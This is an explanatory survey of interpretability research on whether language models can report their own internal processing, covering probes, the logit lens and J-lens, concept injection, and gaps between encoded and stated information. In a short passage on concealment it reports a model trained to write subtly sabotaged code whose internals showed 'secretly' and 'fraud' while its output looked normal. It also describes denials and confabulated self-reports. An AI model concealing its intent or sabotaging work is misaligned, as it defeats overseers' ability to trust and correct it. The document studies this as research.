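# When a model lacks the representations needed to report what it is processing

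## What a model needs in order to report on its own processing

A large language model produces text piece by piece, using a long numerical computation for each piece that users never see. Users often ask about this computation, including how the model reached an answer, how sure it is, and whether it noticed anything odd in a document. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, can now check some of the model's replies, called self-reports, against the computation itself, and the two often disagree. A model may use a piece of information without mentioning it, deny having it, or wrongly explain how it used it. This can happen because the model doesn't report information it could report, lacks the information, or has it in a form that never reaches its output.

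A model's output alone rarely shows why it fails to report something about its own processing. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random each choice of word is. Gemini usually replied, falsely, that it had no such setting. Training might have taught it not to disclose the value, the value might have left no trace in the network, or Gemini might have denied having any internal setting it was asked about. The reply would be the same in each case. The way temperature works partly answers the question, because the setting acts on the scores that come out of the network's last layer, so the model has no direct access to it. For most other questions, nobody knows the answer in advance, and someone has to examine the network itself.

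### From text to the next word

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each token enters the network as an integer. The spelling does not come along. At every token position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers (5,120 of them in OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers publish its weights from every stage of training). This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

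$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. Attention heads, small units within the layer, do part of this computation by carrying information from earlier positions to later ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, and a representation is a pattern in an activation that carries a particular piece of information. After the last layer, a fixed grid of numbers (the unembedding matrix) converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

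A transformer produces statements about itself the same way it produces any other text. It writes "The line has 42 characters", for example, only if something in its activations raises the scores of those tokens.

A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For example, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and recovered the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this limitation the causal gap in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

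The logit lens needs no training. It takes an activation $h_\ell$ from the middle of the network and decodes it with the unembedding matrix $W_U$ as if it were the final activation, computing $\text{softmax}(\text{LN}(h_\ell)W_U)$, where LN is a rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If "Paris" jumps from hundredth place to first at layer 14, that layer probably retrieved the fact. In early layers the lens often returns gibberish, because the activations are not yet in the output format.

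A concept vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one idea. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compute one by recording the average activation over a word such as "lightning" in the phrase "Here is a word: lightning", then subtracting the average for 99 other words. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to change its behavior. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a line 42 characters long, subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count. The model's decision about where to break the line changed accordingly. In concept injection, the experimenter adds a concept vector and then asks the model whether it noticed. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a narrower set of examples. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara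 (2026) fine-tuned a model to say whether someone had altered its activations, and it then judged all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered test runs correctly.

### The chain from information to report

The line-breaking task makes a good running example. Take a text that wraps at 50 characters, with the current line at 42. If the next word is "tin", the line comes to 46 characters and the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line comes to 51 and the model should start a new one. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets this right, though it receives only integers and has to learn the length of each token from experience. Now suppose someone asks a model how long the line is. A true report requires that:

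1. the activations carry the information;
2. they carry it in a form that can raise the scores of the right words;
3. if the question concerns the process and not the line, the activations also represent the process;
4. nothing further along suppresses the answer.

A model can carry information long before it can report it. Rubin and colleagues had OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one of them, and asked the model which sentence someone had altered. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the released base model, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%. The early probe result is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe also beat chance on the untrained network, with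 37.2% accuracy, when the weights were still random. A poor result on one version of the test also doesn't establish that a model is unable to report such changes. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the same released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

Ferrara found a wider gap in eight open-weight models of up to 15 billion parameters. When asked whether their computation had changed, the models did no better than chance over more than 78,000 measurements, while probes on two of them detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but stated lower confidence in it when Ferrara had interfered with its computation. Its stated confidence therefore carried some information about the interference that its answer did not.

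The requirement about process depends on the distinction between first-order and second-order representations. A first-order representation concerns the content of the task, such as the fact that a line has 42 characters. A second-order representation concerns the model's own state or activity, such as the fact that it is counting or that it got the count by adding up token lengths. Psychologists who study perception similarly distinguish doing a task from judging whether one did it correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists four criteria for introspection: accuracy, grounding (a causal link to the state), internality (a link that runs inside the model and not through its own output), and second-order representation. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) quotes the last criterion as requiring the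 description to be more than "a direct translation of the state".

Nobody has a clean test for whether a model represents its own processing. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* imagines training an animal to call out when it sees red. The animal could be responding to a red apple or to a representation of its own seeing, and its behaviour would look identical. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, go further and argue that behavioural evidence alone can never establish strong claims of introspection. Many questions don't require a model to represent its own processing, though. A model needs only a count to answer "How long is the line?", but it needs a representation of the counting itself to answer "How did you know where to break it?"

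The easiest of the four requirements to overlook is that the model must not suppress the report, and there is direct evidence that suppression happens. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector at one of ten marked positions, or at none, in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and asked for the position or the answer "none". One or two attention heads in each model, which they called router heads, helped select the position. A separate set of 32 gate heads, roughly 3 to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported any position at all. When the researchers reset the gate heads to the values they had without the added vector, the model reported a position less often, even though the router heads still supplied the location. The models were small and the signal was artificial, but in this experiment a denial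 did not mean that the information was missing.

### Five reasons for silence

Silence here means any missing report, whether an omission, a denial, an "I don't know", or a stock phrase instead of a specific answer. For example, the model is silent in this sense if it replies that it cannot tell how long the line is.

A model that says it lacks some piece of information may be right. If it never learned how many characters its tokens contain, it has no character count to report, however it is prompted. It also has no information about its sampling temperature, apart from any traces the temperature leaves in the text. But it is hard to prove that a model lacks information. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with their first probes on line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and later concluded that they had been looking for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. If they had stopped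 after those probes, they might have wrongly reported that the model keeps no character count.

The count may also exist and steer the line break, but in a form that only the line-breaking machinery can use, with no connection to the tokens "forty" or "42". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes only a small part of Claude's activity, the J-space, as ready to be put into words, so most of what a model computes may normally be in a form it cannot report. Repeating the same question will not help, but a different one might if it prompts the model to convert the count into something it can state.

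To report how it arrived at its count, a model also needs a representation of the process that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku accumulates token lengths through many attention heads working together. A model could do all of that and state the length correctly without having any representation of having done it. When asked, it would usually produce an explanation anyway. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account it generated included six steps, one of which was reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do. The account most likely came from the many human descriptions of writing in the training data, which makes it a confabulation, a plausible story with no source in the processing it describes.

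A denial can also be learned. Developers train chat models on how to talk about themselves, and a model may pick up the habit of answering that, as a language model, it cannot see characters. The sign of a learned denial is that it stays the same whatever the activations contain. Gemini's claim to have no temperature looks like an example. After Comșa and Shanahan reminded it that it was a language model and therefore had a temperature, it correctly estimated a low setting from the style of its recent replies, but at a high setting it again denied having one.

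In concealment, the model has the count and could state it, but doesn't because of an instruction or something it learned in training. For example, an operator might have told it never to discuss formatting. Anthropic's researchers studied a more worrying case, a model whose training had led it to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, its output could look normal while its J-space contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud".

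Learned denial and concealment can be hard to tell apart. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that models claimed to have experiences far more often when internal features associated with deception and role-play were suppressed. The usual denials may be a kind of concealment, or the intervention may have disrupted a trained script and led the models to follow a different one. The result shows that something inside the models controls how often they make such claims, but not which answer, if either, is true.

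### Accuracy, honesty and self-knowledge

A reply can be wrong about the world, about what the model holds to be true, or about the model itself, and people often confuse these errors. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to classify the character count were typically off by about five characters, which they attributed partly to noise in the model's own representation. Suppose a model's internal estimate for the 42-character line is 45. If it answers "45", it is inaccurate but honest. It would be dishonest if it answered "60" because someone had instructed it to mislead. It could also count the letters one by one and answer "42", which is accurate and honest but doesn't reveal the estimate it used to place the line break. To test self-knowledge, one would have to ask which count the model used for the break, and the correct answer would be 45.

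### Thin and thick accounts of introspection

Researchers disagree about which of these replies count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan propose a minimal definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The model's account of writing the elephant poem fails this test, because imitation explains it better than such a causal link does. The correct temperature estimate passes, because the temperature affected the model's words, which in turn affected the estimate. Comșa and Shanahan defend this low bar by citing theories that people also learn about their own minds by applying to themselves the methods they use to understand others.

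Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. Someone takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and reports a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but they don't count it as introspection. They require privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an outsider lacks. On their definition, a model introspects when it obtains information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less.

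Song and colleagues also tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences that the prompt required to be factual, neutral or "crazy", at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real value. The models were also no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's. These results rule out temperature as an example of privileged access. They are much weaker evidence about states that, unlike temperature, exist in the activations, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or specially trained models may do better.

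Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain privileged access through hunger: you know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to infer it from your face or your words. In their strict version for language models, an observer who has only the input and output text cannot reliably recover the quantity, but the model can, because its internal states encode it. This standard can give a different result from one that compares computational effort. The altered sentence in the OLMo experiment is invisible in the text, so it meets the strict standard, but a simple probe reads it so easily that it might fail the comparison of effort. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses as its criterion whether the model relies on shared computation to make a decision and to report on it, which avoids judging the content of the report.

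Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, sets a stricter requirement. She argues that introspection needs a subject that persists through it, and that feeding a chat history back into the network at every step does not provide one. On her view, a model's first-person report, however rich, is like a fictional character's diary. She adds that a person who feels hungry cannot wonder whether the hunger is someone else's, whereas a model judging its sampling temperature from a passage of text could be judging another system's output. And if self-monitoring were enough, she says, plenty of systems that clearly do not introspect would qualify. The temperature argument is much weaker when the report draws on activations and the text offers no clue. The demand for a persistent subject still stands in that case, but no probe could show whether a model meets it, and Zakharova concedes that some would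 accept a subject that lasts for a single pass through the network.

The definitions give different results when a model reports the length of a line. If the model's internal count causes the answer "42", the report meets the thin definition. It does not show privileged access, because anyone with the text can count the characters. A report of the internal estimate, 45, would come closer to privileged access because the estimate is not in the text. Telling concealment from inability requires examining the causal link first, because a model can withhold the count only if the count could have produced an answer.

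## Machine faults and images: information that is missing or present but unstated

Factories record their robots' joint positions, motor currents and contact forces many times a second. An engineer might give such a recording to a language model and ask whether anything went wrong. If the model misses a fault, its activations may contain no information about the fault, or they may contain information that doesn't affect the answer. An appendix to *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of 69,691 questions about industrial robots, describes an attempt to distinguish these two cases.

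### Does the model represent the fault?

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the recordings as text and saved its residual stream at every layer. They then trained probes to read from it whether the episode (one complete run of a task, such as moving a part) contained a fault, and which of six common faults it was. They also asked the model itself both questions on the same test items, shuffling the six fault options each time. With a fixed order, the model had seemed to favour two of the faults, and shuffling showed that the order had caused this.

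A probe with many inputs and few examples can find a rule that works only by luck, so the researchers used cross-validation. They trained a probe on part of the data and scored it on the rest, rotating which part was held out. They kept everything from one episode on the same side of the split so that a probe could not recognise the episode instead of the fault. They also chose the best layer without looking at the final test items, since picking the highest test score from 37 candidates would inflate the result.

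A further check is a control task, in which the same probe trains on shuffled labels. These labels have no connection to the recordings, so any score the probe gets must come from chance, class balance or memorisation. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on true labels} - \text{accuracy on shuffled labels}$$

Selectivity for fault presence was 0.34, so the probe had found a real pattern. But selectivity doesn't show whether the model learned that pattern or passed it along from the input, so the researchers trained the same kind of probe on simple statistics of the raw signal, such as each channel's mean and maximum, and on a network of the same design with random weights.

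| Accuracy | Was there a fault? | Which of six faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Model's own answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Probe on the trained model | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Probe on raw signal statistics | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The model reported a fault in every episode. It scored 0.37 because only about 38% of the episodes contained a fault, and a model that always answered "no" would have scored about 0.62. The score therefore reflects the mix of episodes and is weak evidence of how well the model can detect faults. An answer that never changes carries no information about the recording, like the fixed yes-or-no reply that Ferrara got from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

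*FactoryBench* classes fault presence as a read-out failure, meaning that the information is in the model but does not reach the answer. This is true only in a weak sense, because a probe reads faults just as well from an untrained network, which has learned nothing about robots. The signal passes through the random weights in a usable form, so the probe may be the only part of the experiment that determines whether there was a fault. Showing that Qwen3-4B detects faults but fails to report them would require a probe that does better on the trained network than on the random one.

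Fault type looks more like a missing representation, but the evidence doesn't establish that either. Over three repeats, probes on the trained and untrained networks both averaged 0.45. That is well above chance, so the activations contain some information about the type of fault, but training seems to have added nothing to it. The researchers say their result doesn't prove the representation is absent. The test set for fault type had only 61 items, so they could have missed a modest benefit from training.

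### Comparing the probe and the answer on each query

Average accuracies don't show which items the probe and the model each get right. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports this item-level comparison for a different task. An AI assistant that can use tools has to work out whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world. Finding this month's utility bills and paying the largest involves all three. Choo and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They also gave the model the definitions and four worked examples and asked it to label the requests itself.

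On 920 test requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.02% of the time, compared with 68.04% for the model's own answers. The gaps for three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were 25 to 38 percentage points. For Llama, Choo and colleagues also report how often only the probe was right and how often only the model was, so we can calculate by subtraction how often both were right and how often neither was.

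| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| **Probe wrong** | 3.6% | 2.4% |

When the probe and the model are both right, the model may have used the information the probe detects or reached the answer another way.

In the 29.6% of requests that only the probe got right, the model may have had the information without stating it. It may also have misunderstood the labels, or the probe may have computed something the model never did. Changing the form of the question can help distinguish these explanations, for example by asking the model to pick the right answer from several instead of producing it.

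The 3.6% that only the model got right show why a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. A few may be lucky guesses among the eight possible combinations of labels. In the rest, the model had the information in a form that the probe missed, or worked it out after the point where the probe was applied.

When both are wrong, a reasonable guess is that the information is missing. But a confusing request or a mistaken label would produce the same result, and this cell contains only 22 requests.

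In the table, the probe was right 94.7% of the time when Llama answered correctly and 92.5% of the time when Llama answered wrongly. If Llama's mistakes came from missing information, the probe should have done much worse on the requests Llama got wrong.

That still doesn't show that Llama had the labels and failed to state them. Classifiers given only the text of the requests, without any language model's activations, got all three labels right 83 to 86% of the time. To test whether the activations add anything, Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock", when the request itself gives the number. The probes' accuracy fell to between 58 and 62%, and the text classifiers' fell to at most 39%. So the activations contain information beyond surface wording, though less than the 94% figure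 suggests.

The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 1,600 examples while the model got four. Some of the labelling rules are conventions that nobody could guess. "Find a hotel" counts as merely looking something up, even if the user means to book. The probe led by only 1.2 points on whether a request changes the world, which the rules tie to the request's explicit verbs, but by 18.5 points on whether it needs outside information. Part of the gap may therefore come from the model interpreting the definitions differently, and Choo and colleagues accept that other prompts or further training might bring out the right labels.

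### Information that a probe can read and a model does not use

Even an accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information, that is, whether changing it inside the network would change what the model does. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three models pictures of coloured blocks and balls and asked about a single object. Probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything else in the scene with almost perfect accuracy, including the number and colours of the background objects. The models did not need any of this for a one-word answer. It is therefore normal for a model to leave information unstated, and the omission needs explaining only when the question asked for that information.

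Technical drawings provide better evidence than factory faults that models can learn relevant information their answers do not reflect. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight models the coordinates of shapes in a drawing and asked how two of the shapes were related, with eight possible answers, such as parallel or tangent. On a score that weights all eight answers equally, where guessing gets about 0.125, probes reached 0.68 to 0.73 and the models' own answers only 0.03 to 0.34. Probes on untrained networks scored 0.17 to 0.22 lower than those on trained ones, so training had made a clear difference, unlike in the factory test.

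Some of the failure came from the models' preferences for particular answer words. Mistral 7B answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time, whatever the shapes. When Liang and colleagues corrected for each model's preferences, scores rose to between 0.14 and 0.38, still far below the probes. Fine-tuning on only 400 examples raised three models' scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70, close to the probes' scores. A classifier trained on the same examples but given only the raw numbers scored no higher than 0.48, so the models' existing representations probably helped. But fine-tuning can change the representations as well as how the model turns them into words. It may have taught the models something new, in which case their earlier wrong answers were not a failure to report.

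Liang and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers directly by moving the activations from the average for unrelated shapes towards the average for parallel ones. This should have produced more answers of "parallel". At the strongest setting, it worked at most 7% of the time, and moving the activations in random directions worked about as well. In another test, they corrupted the activations for one shape and then restored them. This often repaired the prediction, but the prediction came from the probe, so the test doesn't show what the model's answers depend on.

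### Different directions for knowing and saying

A model can represent an answer that it never gives. One way to study this is to train separate probes for what is true and for what the model says. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) did this in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* with mathematics problems, many of which came from a set made unsolvable by a contradiction or a missing fact. Models often invent answers to such problems. One probe learned to detect whether a problem was unsolvable, and another learned to detect whether the model's written response treated it as unsolvable.

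In all seven models, the two probes found different directions in activation space. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.26 to 0.65. Two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would normally have a similarity close to 0, so the directions for knowing and saying overlap considerably. Some of the difference may be noise, because two imperfect estimates of the same direction would not match exactly.

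When Xiros and colleagues told the models that a problem was very likely unsolvable, only the saying probe's output changed in 27 to 55% of cases, and only the knowing probe's output changed in 8 to 13%. The hint mostly changed what the models were going to say. However, the saying probe had an advantage because many of its readings came from positions where the model had already written part of its response.

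In one of their examples, the problem is to count the licence plates with two different letters, but the two letters must also be the same. Llama 3.1 8B multiplied the possibilities together and answered 1170, while the knowing probe classed the problem as unsolvable. The probe's classification of this one problem is weak evidence that the model detected the contradiction and answered anyway, because 81% of the problems in the probe's training data were unsolvable and the probe was less accurate on Llama than on any other model.

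Adding the two directions to the activations gave mixed results. In Qwen3-4B, adding both made the model decline more of the unsolvable problems when the researchers did so only where the knowing probe indicated an unsolvable problem. Without that restriction, the model also declined well over half of the problems it could have solved. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, the same additions shifted the activations as intended but had no measurable effect on how often the models declined. These directions can be read from Llama, but its decision to answer doesn't seem to depend on them, which makes the licence-plate example even harder to interpret.

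### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A linear probe detects information that varies along a single direction, but models store some information differently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. A single direction cannot capture a circle, because Sunday has to be next to Monday as well as Saturday.

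Researchers can also probe for the wrong quantity. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes were trained instead to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. Each piece's colour follows from its owner and whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot read that combination. Researchers who had probed only for black and white might have concluded that the model kept no accurate record of the board.

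A probe's results also depend on which layer it reads and how many examples it is trained on. The best layers for the three labels in Llama 3.1 8B were 7, 14 and 16 out of 32, so a researcher who looked at only one layer could easily underestimate how well the model represents some of the labels. In the drawing experiment, the raw coordinates contained the relation, but a tree-based classifier trained on them scored at most 0.48 after 400 examples, compared with about 0.70 with a much larger training set.

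More powerful probes are less likely to miss information, but their successes are harder to interpret. If a classifier can work out how two shapes are related from their coordinates alone, it could do the same from any activations that preserve the coordinates. Its success would then show that the classifier can compute the relation, even if the model never did.

Information is certain to be missing when two different inputs produce exactly the same vectors at some stage and the information that distinguishes them has no other route through the network. Nothing later in the network can then tell the inputs apart. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, come close enough to this situation for researchers to look for it.

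### Details lost before the language model sees the image

In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and a small connecting network converts those vectors into inputs for the language model. The language model cannot recover a detail that the encoder has discarded, although it may guess it from context. Many of these systems use CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions.

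Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pairs of images that CLIP confuses, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They wrote simple questions about the differences, such as which way a dog is facing. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the models scored below 25%, and GPT-4V, one of the best at the time, scored far below people and often invented details to explain its wrong answers.

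Tong and colleagues argued that the encoder was at fault. Open models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of question as CLIP itself, and mixing in features from DINOv2 improved their answers. This is good evidence that CLIP makes some details hard to use, but it doesn't show that the details are gone. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and the distance between them is nearly a third of their length. A language model could learn to detect a difference of that size. It also usually receives a separate vector for each patch, which can preserve details that a single summary of the image loses.

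Later work supports this more cautious reading. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) argues that a model that generates text can extract more information from an image than CLIP does, even with the same vision encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that CLIP's output already contains readily usable information about what an image shows, and that the language model can largely make up for weaker visual features.

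### Details the language model has but does not use

Researchers can locate a failure by comparing a model's answers with probes at each stage. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did this for the encoder, the connecting network and the language model's output. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. Reading the answer directly from the encoder worked much better than asking the full model, which often did little better than guessing. The visual information remained usable throughout the network, and tuning the prompt helped only slightly. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned one component at a time, training the language model helped most. In these open models, the main problem was that the language model made poor use of what the encoder supplied.

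By late 2026, researchers could estimate how common this problem is. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, then checked whether the right information was present when a model answered wrongly. They used a version of the logit lens, which counted as evidence for red if it ranked "red" above the other colours when applied to the vectors for a traffic light, for example. The image came before the question in the input, so these vectors could not contain information from the question. By this measure, the necessary evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

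A probe can find evidence where there is none, which would make these figures too high. Veikherman and colleagues therefore calculated a lower limit, using copies of the images with noise added over the object in question. If $\mu$ is the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, and $q$ and $q_{\text{noisy}}$ are the shares in which the probe found no evidence in the original and noisy images, then

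$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{q}{q_{\text{noisy}}}$$

The more often the probe detects evidence in the noisy images, the less its positive results are trusted and the lower the resulting lower bound. That bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. It depends on an assumption that nobody can check directly, that the probe would detect evidence no more often when the evidence is truly missing than it does in the noisy images.

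In another experiment, increasing the models' attention from the text to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probe had identified something the models could use. But most of the errors remained, and the method requires someone to mark the object's position in advance.

It is less clear where in the language model the information becomes unusable. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information useful for separating objects from their surroundings builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then drops steeply, so some of it may be lost late in the network. Probes can also overstate how much information comes from the image, because a model may infer that a banana is yellow without using the image. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that such results must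 be checked by removing the image.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the failures. Vision-language models do best when the thing they are asked about has a name, and they struggle to match one nameless part of a shape with another, even when their activations contain enough detail to do it. This fits the tasks where Fu and colleagues found the largest losses. It doesn't explain the traffic light, since "red" is a common word and could already be decoded from the image with the model's own output matrix.

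## Line lengths in Claude: information that is used but not in a form the model can state

With the traffic light, researchers could decode the word "red" from the activations of models that still got colours wrong. By contrast, when Claude continues text with fixed-width lines, it starts new lines in about the right places, so some record of the line's length must be affecting its output. Yet researchers at Anthropic found no number among the words they could decode from its activations while it did this. The number did appear among those words when they asked Claude for the length.

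Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported this result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the J-space. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the earlier line-breaking study used.

### From an activation to the words it could lead to

The logit lens often fails in early layers because it leaves out what the later layers would do to an activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates that effect.

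Suppose the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes by a small amount $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at later ones. For a small change, the shift at position $t'$ is approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction, $A_{t \to t'}$ for short, is a Jacobian, a grid of numbers that gives the effect of every entry in the earlier vector on every entry in the final one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged this grid over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text, which gave one fixed grid per layer:

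$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; t \le t'}{\text{average}}\; A_{t \to t'}$$

To decode an activation, they multiply it by this grid and then apply the model's own unembedding matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The output is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

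The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text mixes an activation's general tendency to produce a word with effects specific to that text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the activation for "spider" might raise the score of "8", because the answer depends on the animal. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts should mostly cancel such effects, leaving the general tendency to produce the word "spider".

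The J-lens also counts effects on later words. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the benefit in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about him, including basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The logit lens is built around the next word and can easily miss such a fact.

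Another method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, and it tends to skip intermediate steps and give the answer early. On a question with the unstated middle step "Mars" and the answer "red", it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

### The shape of the J-space

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a vector for one token, which we can call a word vector. The J-space is the set of activations that a small number of word vectors can build in positive amounts:

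$$x = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here $S$ is the chosen set of words, and the limit $k$ is usually no more than 25. The researchers chose about 25 because, in the middle layers, each further word vector typically improved the fit less than a random direction did.

The J-space contains only activations that can be built from a limited number of word vectors, so it is not a linear subspace. Claude has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so without that limit, the word vectors could typically reproduce any activation, and nothing would lie outside the J-space.

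Three arrows drawn from the centre of a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart, can illustrate the limit. Each arrow stands for a word. If we can combine two arrows in positive amounts, we can reach every point on the sheet. If we can use only one arrow at a time, we can reach only the three rays along the arrows. These rays don't form a subspace, because adding nonzero points from two different rays gives a point on none of them. The J-space has the same structure, with cones of up to 25 dimensions in place of the rays.

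No single projection separates the J-space from everything else, so researchers have to search for the best few words for each activation, which gives only an approximate answer. The share of an activation that counts as J-space depends on $k$, which is 10, 16 or 25 in the paper's different experiments. With $k$ at its typical value for each layer, the J-space explained at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained.

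### Which part of a concept produces its name

The J-lens finds directions by their effect on output, so we would expect changing those directions to affect what Claude says. But Claude might also represent the same concept in other directions that affect its answers just as much. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it.

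Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". The researchers exchanged that word for "Rugby" and left the rest of the activation alone. If $V$ holds the two word vectors and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, then $c = V^\dagger h$ measures how much of each the activation contains, and the edited activation is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ switches the two amounts. Claude then answered "Rugby".

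The main comparison required a representation of each concept that did not come from the J-lens. To get this concept vector, they recorded the activation just before Claude responded to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a J-space part, which was the best combination of 16 word vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

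They repeated the exchange with each part separately, after scaling both to the same size. They also repeated the remainder exchange while holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values in every layer, so that later layers could not use the remainder to put the concept back into the J-space. The table compares the results with those of a similar experiment on two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" In that experiment, the exchange replaced an unstated middle step, for example "spider" with "ant", and counted as a success if the answer matching the replacement came first.

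| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer first |
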